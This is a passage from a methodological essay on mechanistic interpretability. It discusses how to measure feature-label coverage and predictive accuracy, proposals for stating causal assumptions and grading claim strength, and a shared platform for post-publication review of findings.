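Suppose a researcher draws 200 features at random from a dictionary, tries to label all of them, and finds that 90 labels pass a test on new text. Features the researcher cannot label count as failures, so the estimated coverage is 45%, with a 95% interval of about 38% to 52%.

A coverage figure measures how much of the dictionary has been explained, not how much of the model. Lin and Liu cite a study in which Patrick Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Someone who perfectly labelled every feature in the smaller dictionary could report 100% coverage and still miss those features.

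For held-out prediction, a paper can report how closely an explanation's predictions match the new results, beside the score of a simple baseline. McCann, for example, used the first bracket network to predict how much damage ablating each of ten components would do in four other training runs. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the pass mark of 0.99. Ten components give only a rough estimate, but even for the highest correlation, the upper limit of the usual 95% interval is about 0.92. The correlations were this low even though the other runs had copied the first network's input and output weights and three of the four met the pass mark for outputs. Networks that behave almost identically can evidently depend on their parts in different ways, unless the procedure for matching up the parts was at fault.

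Reporting both coverage and predictive accuracy discourages researchers from choosing labels that score well on only one. A vague label such as "related to social situations" can cover many features but predicts little about any of them, while a very narrow label predicts well but covers almost nothing. Lee and colleagues want predictions to go further and identify inputs on which a model will fail before anyone has seen it fail.

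### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu argue that good scores can't support a causal claim unless researchers also state what they are assuming. They ask authors to do five things:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
- name the strategy that supports it;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- for each main assumption, test it, show how much the conclusion depends on it, or say what evidence would count against it;
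- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumption that patching does not activate pathways that are normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues later showed how that assumption can fail.

Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers to show that the rule is needed. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight wholly or partly substituted a score such as faithfulness for them. They also found no such section in another 30 papers, but their coders read only abstracts and basic details, where one was unlikely to appear. Two coders judging how fully those papers disclosed their assumptions agreed only 57% of the time.

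The smaller audit is also open to dispute. It lists no test in Wang and colleagues' paper that could have refuted the claim, although they searched for sets of heads that would expose gaps in their circuit and reported that the circuit failed this test. It also places Bricken and colleagues' features in GPT-2, but they came from a much smaller, one-layer model. The audits are reasonable evidence that dedicated sections are rare, but they don't show that researchers leave their assumptions untested.

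Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined the wording of claims instead. They rank claims by the evidence each one needs. For example, the claim that some activations predict when a model will refuse a request is modest. Showing that changing those activations makes refusals more common requires an intervention. Establishing that a particular change would have made the model refuse a specific request that it granted is harder still.

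A pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. That figure depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" in their strongest sense, and the researchers accept that many authors may use them only by convention. The audit is therefore better evidence that papers word their claims loosely than that their findings are false.

Lin and Liu consider the objection that authors would fill the new sections with boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should look for real tests. The objection still has force, because any author can write that patching is assumed to leave dormant pathways alone without testing it, and it took an experiment to find a case where that assumption was false.

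### Review after publication

Most of the corrections to the findings in earlier sections appeared in separate papers, often years later. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a shared platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and small corrections to a published claim at any time. Its main example is the dispute over networks that combine permutations, which took a third paper to resolve.

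The platform would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that anyone could propose to revise. It would also track the assumptions behind each claim and warn people following the claim if one of them fails. This could have helped Fu and colleagues, who justified a test by citing a claim about induction heads that its authors had presented as tentative. A place for negative results would also reduce cherry-picking, since a circuit that fails on new prompts is rarely enough for a paper on its own.

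Nobody uses the platform yet, and its success depends on unpaid checking that currently does little for a researcher's career. Lan and colleagues hope that public profiles and credit for small contributions would change this. They also warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist, because a study that follows every guideline can look more rigorous than it is.

### Measures that nobody trusts yet

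Olah and Jermyn defend the view that a young field should distrust its own numbers, which is a challenge to all these proposals. Lan and colleagues partly agree. They think interpretability benefited from starting out informally, but that it now has enough experience to begin setting standards.

The two preregistered studies give the sceptics some support. Richards obtained a precise answer about a quantity whose meaning is still unclear, and McCann's first choice of predictor was useless. Requiring either measure would have harmed the field. Pass marks are therefore most useful for claims that researchers already know how to test, such as whether an attention head copies a repeated token.

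Other remedies need much less agreement about measurement. Researchers can report how many prompts they tried, choose examples at random and publish failures without first deciding whether "feature" is the right basic idea. Null models also work with qualitative judgement, as long as a colleague mixes in pictures from a random network without labelling them.
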